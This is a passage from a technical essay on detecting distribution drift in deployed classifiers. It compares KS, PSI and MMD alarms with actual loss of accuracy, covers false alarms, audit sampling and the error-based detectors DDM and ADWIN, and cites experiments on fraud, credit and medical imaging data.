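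Hinder and colleagues prove that a stream drifts exactly when its data and their arrival time are statistically dependent. This supports the method in theory, because a classifier can predict the period from the input only if the two are dependent.

Rabanser and colleagues instead compare the second classifier's accuracy with 50% in a binomial test. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The best possible rule in Case 1 calls an input new if it lies more than 2.5 from 0, and is right 69% of the time. A logistic regression on x alone would do no better than guessing, because it can only place one cut and the inputs have moved outwards on both sides. A decision tree could find both cuts. So the test may fail to raise an alarm simply because the second classifier was too simple.

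### The size of the shift and the size of the harm

The table gives the KS distance and the PSI for several changes from the previous section, without sampling noise. The PSI uses the same four bins throughout.

| Change | KS distance | PSI | Error with the old boundary | Error that retraining could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: classes move apart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.13% | None |
| Case 2: inputs gather round 0 | 0.40 | 4.2 | 22% | None |
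| Case 3: inputs between 0 and 2 change class | 0 | 0 | 26% | 25 points |
| Both classes shift by 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.5% | 0.2 points |
| Both classes shift by 1 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 8% | 5.7 points |

Case 1 and the shift by 1 have the same KS distance, but Case 1 improves the classifier while the shift by 1 more than triples its error. The PSI is higher for Case 1 than for the harmful shift. The distances are largest in Case 2, where retraining gains nothing, and smallest in Case 3, where it gains the most. Raising the alarm threshold would not help, because any threshold high enough to prevent an alarm in Case 1 would also prevent one for the shift by 1.

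### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a pure change in P(Y|X)

The zeros for Case 3 are not a weakness of these two measures. Take any procedure that receives the old and new inputs and either raises an alarm or does not. It may also use the classifier's scores, which are functions of the inputs, and the labels of the reference window, which date from before any change. Now compare two worlds. In one, nothing has changed. In the other, P(Y|X) has changed but P(X) has not. Everything the procedure receives has the same distribution in both worlds, so

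P(alarm | P(Y|X) has changed) = P(alarm | nothing has changed)

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in Case 3. The argument applies to every function of the inputs, including measures of the classifier's uncertainty. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of it for models that rank stocks. If only P(Y|X) changes, no summary of scores computed from the inputs does better than chance at detecting the change.

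Experimental results match the proof. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two domains and found exactly zero change in all of its substitute measures. Pullu and colleagues used 20 artificial streams from five families, built so that P(Y|X) changes while P(X) does not. The PSI and three other single-feature measures detected none of the changes in four families. They detected changes in the fifth only because a fault in the data generator had left a trace.

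MMD detected the changes in all five families. This is consistent with the proof, because Pullu and colleagues included the true class among the columns they compared. A team without labels could put the classifier's prediction in that column, but the prediction is a function of the input, so it adds no information about P(Y|X).

The same reasoning applies when P(X) does change. In Case 1, the new inputs gather around −3 and 3. The error is 0.13% if the two groups keep their labels and 99.87% if they swap them, but the inputs look the same either way. So even a correct alarm gives no information about harm unless the team assumes something about how the labels behave.

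### Shifts that do not affect the predictions

A drift alarm can be needless for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: the shift is real but harmless, the shift is too small to matter, or there is no shift.

A real shift does no harm if it is in a direction that affects neither the classifier's predictions nor the true labels. Suppose a fraud filter flags a payment when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold, and the true risk of fraud also depends only on this sum. The error rate then stays the same under any change in the inputs that doesn't alter the distribution of the sum, such as a change only in a feature with zero weight.

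Rabanser and colleagues found such a shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. They used the views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and those from 180 to 355 degrees as the current data. The tests clearly separated the two sets, but the classifier was as accurate on the second as on the first. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which contain handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A KS test comparing the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 · 10⁻⁵, yet the shift was harmless according to their check for harm.

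In business data, an irrelevant column such as an identification number may set off the alarm. Pullu and colleagues injected an artificial change into Trendyol's table and ran KS tests on 11 columns in 50 successive portions of the data. The tests raised an alarm in every portion, before and after the change. Two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, had a KS distance of about 0.20 throughout, while the column that was changed reached only 0.06. Sampling may also have contributed, because the researchers took the first rows of each portion instead of a random sample. They did not test whether the identifiers or the sampling caused the alarms, but removing the identifiers or sampling both windows in the same way would be a sensible precaution.

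A team can avoid some of these alarms by monitoring the classifier's scores instead of the raw features, since a feature the classifier ignores cannot change its scores. This also made the tests more sensitive in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, where KS tests on 1,000 test images detected 70% of the simulated shifts when run on the scores and 54% when run on the raw pixels. Monitoring the scores would not prevent the alarm in Case 1, where the inputs have moved away from the boundary and the scores have changed even though the classifier is right more often.

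*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticized existing methods that work without labels because they respond to any change in the data, whether or not it affects classification, and so produce many false alarms.

### Large windows and trivial shifts

The KS threshold shrinks as the windows grow. With a million inputs in each window, it is 1.36 · √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.0019. If a normally distributed feature shifts by a small fraction d of its standard deviation, the KS distance is about 0.4 · d, so a shift of 0.005 standard deviations is enough to reach the threshold. For adults whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, this is a shift of about a third of a millimetre.

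Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from credit scoring. A bank built its model on 100,000 customers, half of them men, and men make up 50.5% of the 100,000 customers it now reviews. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would have to conclude that its population has changed. The share of men probably has changed, but few people would consider half a percentage point important. The PSI for the same change is only 0.0001, because it measures the size of the shift rather than the strength of the evidence for it.

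One remedy is to test whether a shift exceeds a stated tolerance, instead of whether there is any shift at all. Potgieter and colleagues propose such a test, where a bank chooses the largest acceptable change in any risk category's share of borrowers. But their recommended tolerance partly undermines this approach because it is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows, which a fixed tolerance would not. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, the tolerance is about 15 borrowers in a category of 500, or 3%. With a million borrowers, the same rule would allow a change of about 150 in a category of 50,000, or 0.3%.

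Even a fixed tolerance for change in the inputs does not limit prediction errors, as the zoom-in drift example showed. Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they review detect a change in customers' attributes but do not show its effect on the predictions.

### Repeated tests

Some alarms occur although nothing has changed. A team that tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level can expect at least one false alarm on about 51% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and each alarm would take time to investigate.

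The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each feature to 0.05/14, or 0.0036. For windows of 1,000, this raises the KS threshold from 0.061 to 0.080 and reduces the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% a day. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still up to 79%. To keep it below 5% for the month, the team would have to correct for all 420 tests, which raises the threshold to 0.099. The detector then misses more of the small real shifts, some of which may be harmful.

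These corrections address only alarms caused by chance. The shift in Case 1 is harmless, but its KS distance of 0.19 would trigger an alarm under any of these thresholds, and would do so every day until somebody replaced the reference window.

### Small batches and the PSI

The usual PSI limits do not depend on batch size, which causes false alarms when batches are small. Suppose a feature has ten equally common bins and a batch has 50 inputs. Each bin should contain five, but counts of two or nine are not unusual. A bin with two inputs adds 0.055 to the PSI and a bin with nine adds 0.047, so these two bins alone bring the PSI to the limit of 0.10.

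More generally, if the reference shares are fixed and nothing has changed, n · PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the batch size and B the number of bins. Such a variable has an average of B − 1, so

average PSI without any shift ≈ (B − 1) / n

With ten bins, this is 0.18 for a batch of 50, 0.09 for a batch of 100 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches of each size. With no shift, the PSI reached 0.25, the level at which a bank might rebuild its model, in 23.6% of batches of 50 and 0.9% of batches of 100. It never reached that level in batches of 200.

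Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured what this means for daily monitoring. The data came from the Adult Income dataset, which describes people by 14 features such as age and occupation. Each simulated day supplied a random batch from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised the following number of false alarms, averaged over five runs:

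| Batch size | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

The figures move in the direction the formula predicts, but those for batches of 100 and 150 are higher than predicted. With 14 independent features, the chi-square approximation gives false alarms on about 7 of 30 days at a batch size of 100. The difference probably arises because several columns in this dataset are very lopsided. For example, most people in it have the same native country, so some bins are nearly empty and the approximation fails. A batch size that is safe for one dataset may therefore be too small for another. A team can find a safe size for its own data by drawing random batches from the reference data and counting the alarms.

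Singh's results for the KS test are less useful. Uncorrected tests of 14 features at the 0.05 level should raise false alarms on roughly 15 of 30 days. Dependent features or features with few distinct values would lower this number, but probably not to the reported average of less than one. The paper also gives the corrected level, 0.05/14, as 0.007 instead of 0.0036, and reports identical counts with and without the correction.

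### A comparison from 2022

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) say that *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* is the first study to compare distribution-only detectors with error-based ones. They used artificial streams and two real datasets in which earlier research had identified when a drift occurred. One records electricity prices in New South Wales, where the market changed on 2 May 1997, and the other records flight delays, which follow a different pattern from Friday to Sunday than on other days. They counted an alarm as false if it came before the identified drift.

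On both real datasets, most distribution-only detectors raised an alarm for every batch before the drift. One version avoided false alarms on the electricity data and still found the drift, but it detected nothing on the flight data. The researchers suggest that these detectors respond to small changes that may not affect the model. The evidence is limited because each dataset had only about two batches before the drift, so the false-alarm rate could take few values other than 0, 0.5 and 1.

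Error-based detectors also raised false alarms. The best of them, ADWIN, raised none on the electricity data with any of the five classifiers tested, but on the flight data it raised one for at least half of the early batches. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, still consider these detectors better at avoiding false alarms because they respond only when performance changes, but note that they need quick feedback.

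### The case for monitoring inputs anyway

Quick feedback on a model's accuracy is often unavailable. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe credit models that predict whether a customer will default within 12 months. The bank must wait until the year is over to compare predictions with outcomes, but it can immediately compare the attributes of this month's applicants with those of the customers used to develop the model. If a shift in those attributes accompanies a loss of accuracy, the bank gains most of a year to respond. Potgieter and colleagues note that many regulators require the current population to resemble the one used to develop the model, so many banks have little choice but to make the comparison.

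Input monitoring can also find faults in the data themselves. Hinder and colleagues cite degrading sensors and malfunctioning equipment as reasons to monitor a stream even when no classifier depends on it. In a payment system, a software update might switch amounts from euros to cents, making every value 100 times larger. A KS test would detect this within the first batch, long before any fraud labels arrived. *MAGDiff* (2023) adds that a shift with little effect on accuracy can still indicate wrong assumptions or changed conditions of use.

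The detector cannot distinguish a new kind of customer from a new way of measuring the same customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, adding one enquiry to everyone's record. The researchers class this as a change without any real effect on the model's accuracy, but that seems too generous, because the scorecard would now overstate the risk of many customers. An alarm would be justified, and the right response would be to leave the marketing enquiries out of the count. For the payments in cents, the right response would be to repair the data feed, because a classifier retrained on the faulty amounts would fail as soon as somebody corrected them.

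## How often input drift and lost accuracy come apart

The examples so far show that a classifier's inputs can drift without making it less accurate, but not how often this happens in practice. Several studies have tracked both the inputs and the accuracy of the same classifiers. Some found large shifts with no measurable loss, and others found a loss after almost every shift. No general rate exists, mainly because researchers choose their shifts in different ways and disagree on how large a loss must be to count.

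### Covariate shift and concept drift under controlled conditions

Comparing the harm from covariate shift with the harm from concept drift requires data in which only one of them occurs. Such data are rare in practice, so *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2026) constructs them from five real streams of data on card payments, electricity prices, web traffic, forest types and Nebraska weather.

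They used a drift detector to split each stream into batches, then shuffled the examples within each batch to remove any remaining drift. They then trained a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from the input and the batch number. This model could label the inputs of one batch as if they had arrived during another. They combined the inputs of every batch with the labelling rule of every batch, which produced pairs of datasets that differed only in P(X) and pairs that differed only in P(Y|X). In the card and web data, the natural concept drift was too weak to use, so they flipped the labels in parts of the input space instead.

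For comparison, they added five artificial streams that are standard in drift research. They trained five types of classifier on 400 examples and tested each on three batches of 200: one without drift, one with covariate shift and one with concept drift. They repeated this 500 times per stream and counted how often each classifier scored lower on a drifted batch than on the undrifted one. If drift had no effect, it would score lower about half the time.

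Covariate shift and concept drift both lowered performance for every type of classifier. The effect was strong on the artificial streams, where concept drift did more harm than covariate shift, consistent with earlier literature. The effect was much weaker on the real streams, where covariate shift did slightly more harm than concept drift for every type except support vector machines. In the three real streams with natural concept drift and no flipped labels, covariate shift did more harm for every type, including support vector machines.

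Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, summarize this as a marginal rise in loss on real data. But the published figures show how often performance fell, not by how much. Suppose a shift lowers a classifier's true accuracy from 80% to 78%. With batches of 200, random variation means the classifier would score lower on the drifted batch only about two thirds of the time. One team might consider that 2-point loss harmful, while another might ignore it. The method may also understate natural concept drift, because the random forest can reproduce only the changes it learned.

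In 2022, Hinder and colleagues found more consistent losses in accuracy. They tested eight types of classifier on eight artificial and three real datasets, with 1,000 repetitions. Covariate shift and concept drift each reduced accuracy significantly in every combination, except that the effect of covariate shift was inconclusive for two linear classifiers on an artificial dataset called AGRAWAL.

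The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers in 2022 created all the shifts themselves, even in the real datasets. They shuffled the real data to remove natural drift, switched labels to produce concept drift, and used a random decision tree to divide the input space and produce covariate shift. The classifiers probably had to make predictions in regions with little training data, as in expansionary drift. Also, with 1,000 repetitions, even a tiny average loss can be statistically significant. The 2022 experiments show that covariate shift can harm almost any type of classifier, but the 2026 experiments are better evidence about natural shifts, which seem to be milder.

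If natural drift is mild, old data may remain useful even when some of their labels are out of date. In a second experiment in 2026, Hinder and colleagues added 200 examples from a drifted batch to the 400 training examples. On the real streams without flipped labels, the larger training set improved the classifier more often than not, even when the added examples followed a different labelling rule, apparently because the benefit of 50% more data outweighed the harm from conflicting labels. But on most of the artificial streams, adding examples from before or after a concept drift made nearly every type of classifier worse in more than 85% of repetitions.

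Restarting training after a correct concept drift alarm can make a classifier worse. Vaquet and Hinder ran three detectors on artificial streams with one abrupt concept drift each, and restarted the classifier's training at every alarm. This helped on streams with severe drift. On SEA, a type of stream with mild drift, the classifier made more errors when it restarted after a detector found the drift than when it kept learning without restarts. More false alarms were associated with a higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of stream, classifier and detector.

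### Where large losses come from in tabular data

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined why classifiers lose accuracy when the data distribution changes. The latest version of the study covers eight tabular datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, with a classifier trained on one distribution in each pair and tested on the other. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, 80% had most of their loss explained by a change in P(Y|X). Changes in the inputs were prominent only in a comparison over time.

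To separate the two causes, one can use a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It constructs a set of shared inputs, S, that are reasonably common in both the old and the new data. If E_old(S) is the classifier's error on these inputs under the old labelling rule and E_new(S) its error under the new one, then

new error − old error = [E_old(S) − old error] + [E_new(S) − E_old(S)] + [new error − E_new(S)]

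The middle bracket measures the effect of concept drift, because it changes the labelling rule while holding the inputs fixed. The first and last brackets measure the effect of changes in the inputs under a fixed rule. The first is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, as in Case 2 of the earlier example, and the last is large if the classifier makes many mistakes on inputs that were rare in training. The method needs labels from both periods, but it can help a team choose between reweighting the old data, adding a missing feature and collecting new data.

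The 80% figure is the share of large losses that came mainly from concept drift. It does not show how many shifts are harmful, because the researchers selected the pairs for their losses. It is still a warning for anyone who monitors only inputs, which may not reveal concept drift. A follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), extends the evidence to 7,650 pairs of places in three datasets, but its aim is to make classifiers adapt better, so it does not measure how often shifts are harmful either.

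Recent fraud data show the opposite pattern, with large changes in the inputs and no detectable loss of performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a random forest on an initial period and tested it on four later windows. In each window, between 202 and 264 of the 376 features (54% to 70%) had changed significantly. After correction for repeated tests, the model's performance had not fallen significantly in any of them.

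The researchers also checked for concept drift by testing whether adding the label Y to the features helped to tell one period from another, as it should have if P(Y|X) had changed. It made no significant difference in any window. A team that retrained whenever most features had drifted would have retrained four times, probably for little gain. Neither test rules out a small loss, though, because only a large loss would be detectable in a window with few frauds.

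A shift that looks small in the inputs can more than double a forecasting model's error. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a system for forecasting demand in supply chains, and measured its error as the total deviation from actual demand divided by total demand. A mild shift, which changed the distribution by 10% to 15%, raised this error from 0.048 to 0.126, and retraining reduced it to 0.069. A shift of more than 30% raised the error to 0.217, and retraining reduced it to 0.098. Any change in a forecast changes its error, whereas a classifier's answer changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary.

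*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that engineers often track feature drift instead of measuring performance, although earlier research has found only a weak correlation between the two. The paper suggests asking instead how much performance the team would recover by fixing each problem, and it treats data pipeline faults separately from changes in the world.

### Evidence from hospitals

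Hospitals are useful for studying this question because diagnoses and deaths eventually provide labels. The 2023 paper *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* described a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays and reported that drift and lost accuracy occurred together. The model's AUC fell in every test set where the researchers introduced X-ray machines from another manufacturer, patients of other ages or images from the emergency department.

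In a much larger study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found drift without a loss of performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a classifier that looked for 14 conditions. An MMD test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the start and end of the pandemic's first wave, with some delay, but the average AUC hardly changed.

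This average may hide losses for individual diagnoses. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospitals, average performance changed by less than 3%, but performance on some of the 14 conditions changed more. A team that averages over all conditions could therefore call a shift harmless even though the classifier has become worse at finding one disease.

The alarms also depended on factors other than harm. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered one, but the increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. Sample size mattered, as it did with the KS test. With 4,000 images, a 40% increase in the proportion of men triggered an alarm, but with 500 images, none of the increases tested did.

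Some of the same researchers later found a closer link between drift and worse model performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted death within two weeks. They ran an MMD test on the model's outputs to compare age groups, types of hospital, sources of admission and periods with different laboratory practices. The shifts they detected coincided with a lower AUC, a lower AUPRC or both. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a model finds rare cases without too many false alarms.

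Some of these losses were large. The AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. Differences between men and women, and an upgrade of a third blood test, triggered no alarm. But we can't estimate a general rate from this study either, because the researchers deliberately chose situations that might be harmful. Whether performance fell also depended on the measure. When they transferred a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26.

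Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, went further and constructed shifts that could not do any harm. They used two public neural networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each network first converts an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and its last layer then computes the scores for the diseases as

z = W · h + b

where W and b are fixed after training. Like a change in a feature with zero weight in the fraud filter, a change δ in h has no effect on the scores if W · δ = 0. For five diseases, W has five rows, which leaves 1,024 − 5 = 1,019 independent directions of this kind.

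The researchers moved h in such directions, with the stricter requirement that all 18 of the network's outputs stay the same. A detector monitoring h raised an alarm in all six trials, and one monitoring the five disease scores raised none. The alarms were correct, since h had changed, but retraining in response would have been pointless.

They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, which gave 60 combinations of alteration and network. The detector on h raised an alarm in 97% of them and the detector on the scores in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in h, measured by squared length, was in directions that could not affect the five scores. In 22 of the 60 combinations, the network's probabilities became better calibrated (closer to the observed frequencies). These networks were not very accurate, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better ones gave similar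 results, with alarms in 57 of 60 combinations on h and 36 on the scores. All these alterations were stress tests, so a hospital should not expect the same percentages in normal operation.

### Why these results do not add up to one rate

Measuring how often input drift lowers accuracy requires a count of all shifts, including the harmless ones, and nobody has this count for real data. A stream of payments or X-rays arrives without a record of when its distribution changed. Researchers can use known events, such as a market reform or a pandemic, but other changes may have gone unnoticed. *OEBench* (2023), a collection of real data streams for testing learning methods, avoided this problem by comparing two streams with randomly shuffled copies of themselves. The error rose in sudden spikes on the original streams and fell steadily on the shuffled ones. Since shuffling removes both data drift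 and concept drift, this comparison cannot show which of them caused the spikes.

Researchers could instead use a detector to label the drift, but the choice of detector then affects the answer. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness and Necessity* that most methods infer drift from changes in a classifier's loss. A study that uses such a method will find that drift almost always affects performance, because it never counts a shift that leaves the loss unchanged. If the detector monitors only the input distribution, the study will miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, making harmful drift look rarer than it is.

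The number of recorded shifts also depends on which time windows a team compares. Suppose a bank's customers shop differently at weekends. If the bank compares every Saturday with the Friday before, it may record 52 harmless shifts a year, but if it compares whole weeks, it may record none. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that perceived drift can come from the choice of windows rather than a change in the process that generates the data, and that researchers can rarely verify drift in practice.

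Researchers know the timing and type of every shift in an artificial stream, but only because they chose them. Vaquet and Hinder used only abrupt concept drift because milder drift would mostly have gone undetected. This is sensible for a test of detectors, but it may make harmful shifts more common than they are in practice. A few real datasets offer a compromise. In the INSECTS recordings, for example, experimenters controlled the temperature around flying insects, so they know when the conditions changed.

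Even an agreed list of shifts would not settle how many are harmful, because that depends on the classifier and on how much lost accuracy is tolerated. In the 2026 experiments on artificial streams, adding training data from after a covariate shift usually helped flexible classifiers such as random forests and usually hurt linear ones. Studies also set different tolerances. Wang and colleagues counted only losses above 8 points, while Hinder and colleagues counted any decrease. In the example with two normal classes, shifting both by 0.2 raises the error by 0.2 points, which is harmful if the tolerance is 0.1 points but harmless if it is 1 point.

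The choice of performance measure also matters. In the X-ray study by Badea and colleagues, changes in the average predicted probability best indicated errors in the probabilities, but changes in h best indicated losses in AUC. A rate from one field should not be applied to another. In malware detection, attackers change their programs so that detectors misclassify them, so harmful shifts are probably more common than in most hospitals or shops.

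### What a rate would mean for an alarm

A team that did know the rate for its own classifier would still need to know how its detector responds to harmful and harmless shifts. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) · P(harmful) / [P(alarm | harmful) · P(harmful) + P(alarm | harmless) · P(harmless)]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one shift in five is harmful, and the detector raises an alarm for 90% of harmful shifts and 60% of harmless ones. Out of 100 shifts, 20 are harmful and cause 18 alarms, while 80 are harmless and cause 48. Only 18 of the 66 alarms concern a harmful shift, so an alarm raises the probability of harm by just 7 points, from 20% to 27%.

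The result changes considerably with the assumptions. In the table, the detector always catches 90% of harmful shifts.

| Shifts that are harmful | Harmless shifts that cause an alarm | Alarms that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% |

A detector that responds to almost every shift gives almost no information about harm. In the X-ray study, the detector on h raised an alarm in 58 of 60 combinations, and calibration worsened in 38 of the 60 (63%). Whichever two combinations had no alarm, calibration worsened in 36 to 38 of the 58 with one, or 62% to 66%. Predicting worse calibration after every alarm would therefore have been right about as often as predicting it for every combination.

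The assumed 90% detection rate is also too high if some harmful shifts are concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The detector flags these no more often than its false-alarm rate, for example 5%. If they make up half of all harmful shifts, the detector catches only 47.5% of the total, and the share of alarms that matter falls from 27% to 17%. This is below the original 20%, so an alarm would indicate a slightly lower probability of harm. Without an alarm, the probability would be 25%.

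A team can estimate the share of alarms that matter by checking, once the labels have arrived, how often the model's error exceeded the team's tolerance after past alarms. Most teams will have few past alarms to count. If 5 of 20 signaled a harmful shift, the best estimate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, even if the alarms are independent and conditions have stayed the same. This range shows that retraining at every alarm would often be unnecessary, but it is too wide for a team to decide from it whether a particular alarm can be ignored.

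## Checking the classifier when labels are available

A team that can label recent inputs can measure the classifier's current error instead of relying on past alarms, which are a poor guide to the next one.

### The audit sample

An audit sample is a random selection of current inputs for which the team obtains the true labels. If the classifier gets a share p of n inputs wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error extends on either side of p by about

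margin = 1.96 · √[p · (1 − p) / n]

In the example with two normal classes, the error was 2.3% before any drift. At that rate, 500 labels give a margin of 1.3 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

| Error rate | Margin with 500 labels | Labels for a margin of 1 point | Labels for a margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.3 points | 860 | 3,450 |
| 8% | 2.4 points | 2,830 | 11,300 |
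| 22% | 3.6 points | 6,590 | 26,400 |

The number of labels a team needs depends on how large a rise in the error rate it will accept. Suppose it accepts a rise of 1 percentage point, from 2.3% to 3.3%. If the classifier gets 40 of 500 inputs wrong, the interval runs from 5.6% to 10.4%, so the shift is harmful. If it gets 12 wrong, the formula gives 1.1% to 3.7%, but it is inaccurate with so few mistakes. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, runs from 1.4% to 4.1%. Both intervals include 3.3%, so the sample can't show whether the rise is acceptable. With the same share of mistakes, the team would need about 1,500 labels to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval down to 3.3%. Confirming a rise from 2.3% to 2.5% would take more than 23,000 labels, which few teams would pay for.

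The sample has to be random, so a fraud team cannot just use the labels that happen to arrive. The sample should also come only from the period after the suspected change. If the error rate rose from 2.3% to 8% ten days ago, a sample from the past 30 days would have an error rate of about 4.2%.

Most of the labels in a simple random sample go to inputs that the classifier almost certainly gets right. In the example, inputs between −1 and 1 make up 16% of the total but account for 94% of the mistakes. If the team labels 250 inputs from this range and 250 from outside it, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all inputs, the margin of error falls from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The team should still label inputs far from the boundary, because drift can cause mistakes there. In Case 3, where the inputs between 0 and 2 change class, about two thirds of the mistakes lie above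 1.

### Whether a new model would do better

A rise in error does not show that retraining will help, since the inputs may have become more ambiguous, as in Case 2. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* also lists noisy data and a poorly fitted model as causes of falling performance besides concept drift. The direct test is to train a candidate model on part of the recent labelled data and compare it with the old model on the rest.

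Both models should be tested on the same inputs. The difference between their error rates then depends only on the inputs where their predictions differ, and with two classes, exactly one model is correct on each of these. Suppose both classes have shifted by 1, the old model's boundary is still at 0, and the candidate has learned the new best boundary at 1. The predictions differ only for inputs between 0 and 1, which make up about 8% of the total, or about 39 of 500 test inputs. The old model gets about 34 of these wrong and the candidate about 5. The candidate's error rate is therefore 5.7 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

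The team can compare the models with fewer labels by labeling only inputs on which they disagree, since it can find these without labels. If it uses all 500 labels on such inputs, the margin of error for the difference between the models shrinks to about 0.5 points. The team still needs the audit sample to estimate how often both models are wrong.

The test data should come from a later period than the candidate's training data. Neighbouring examples in a stream often resemble each other, so a random split would inflate the candidate's score by letting it train on near-copies of the test cases. This resemblance can be strong. On the electricity data from New South Wales, *Challenges in Benchmarking* reports that repeating the previous label was right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for a naive Bayes classifier that retrained after drift alarms.

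If the candidate is no better, training this type of model on these labels doesn't help. The candidate may have had too few labels to train on, or the features may lack information that has become important.

### Detectors that count mistakes

Where labels keep arriving, an error-based detector can monitor the error continuously. In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which uses the same formula as the audit sample. After i labels, it computes the error so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √[p(1 − p)/i]. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest, and has two alarm levels:

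warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

When the error reaches the drift level, the program trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error falls again before reaching that level, the program treats the warning as a false alarm.

Because p averages over the whole history, DDM reacts more slowly the longer the classifier has worked well. Suppose the error rate is 2.3% for 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 8%. If errors occur at exactly these average rates, DDM reaches the drift level about 190 inputs after the jump. If the jump comes after 10,000 inputs instead, DDM takes about 550. According to Khan and Sadaoui, a later version, RDDM, discards outdated examples to reduce this delay.

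Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, in most of which the two classes swap places at the change. Detection lowered the final error of a neural network and a decision tree on all eight. On one dataset, it cut the network's error from 35% to 0.2%. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, improved on only four, stayed the same on one and got slightly worse on three. The benefit of relearning therefore depended on the model, even when the rule had really changed.

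ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, addresses the problem of the long history. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine the length of the window. The program keeps a list of recent mistakes and correct answers, tries different ways to cut it into an older and a newer part, and drops old entries if the two error rates differ by more than

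ε = √[ln(4n / δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

The whole list has n entries, its two parts have n_old and n_new, and δ limits the rate of false alarms. With 1,000 entries in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 11 percentage points, so a rise from 2.3% to 8% would go undetected until each part had about 4,100 entries. The bound is loose for a classifier that is nearly always right, and common implementations use a tighter one that accounts for the variance of the mistakes.

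Both detectors receive only a sequence of right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers rises to 22% in Case 2 and 26% in Case 3, and nothing else in the sequence distinguishes ambiguous inputs from a changed rule. Khan and Sadaoui consider it a weakness that these methods may miss drift that doesn't affect performance, but this is an advantage for a team that only wants to know when performance drops.

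### Splitting the change into inputs and rule

To separate the two causes, a team can estimate what the error would be if only the inputs had changed. It trains a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and uses the classifier's probabilities to estimate how much more or less common each old input has become. It then recomputes the old model's error on the old labelled data, giving more weight to inputs that are now more common. The result is an estimate of the current error if P(Y|X) has stayed the same, which the team can compare with the error measured on the audit sample.

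| Change | Error before | Predicted from the new inputs alone | Actual error now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: inputs gather round 0 | 2.3% | 22% | 22% |
| Case 3: inputs between 0 and 2 change class | 2.3% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Both classes shift by 1 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 8% |

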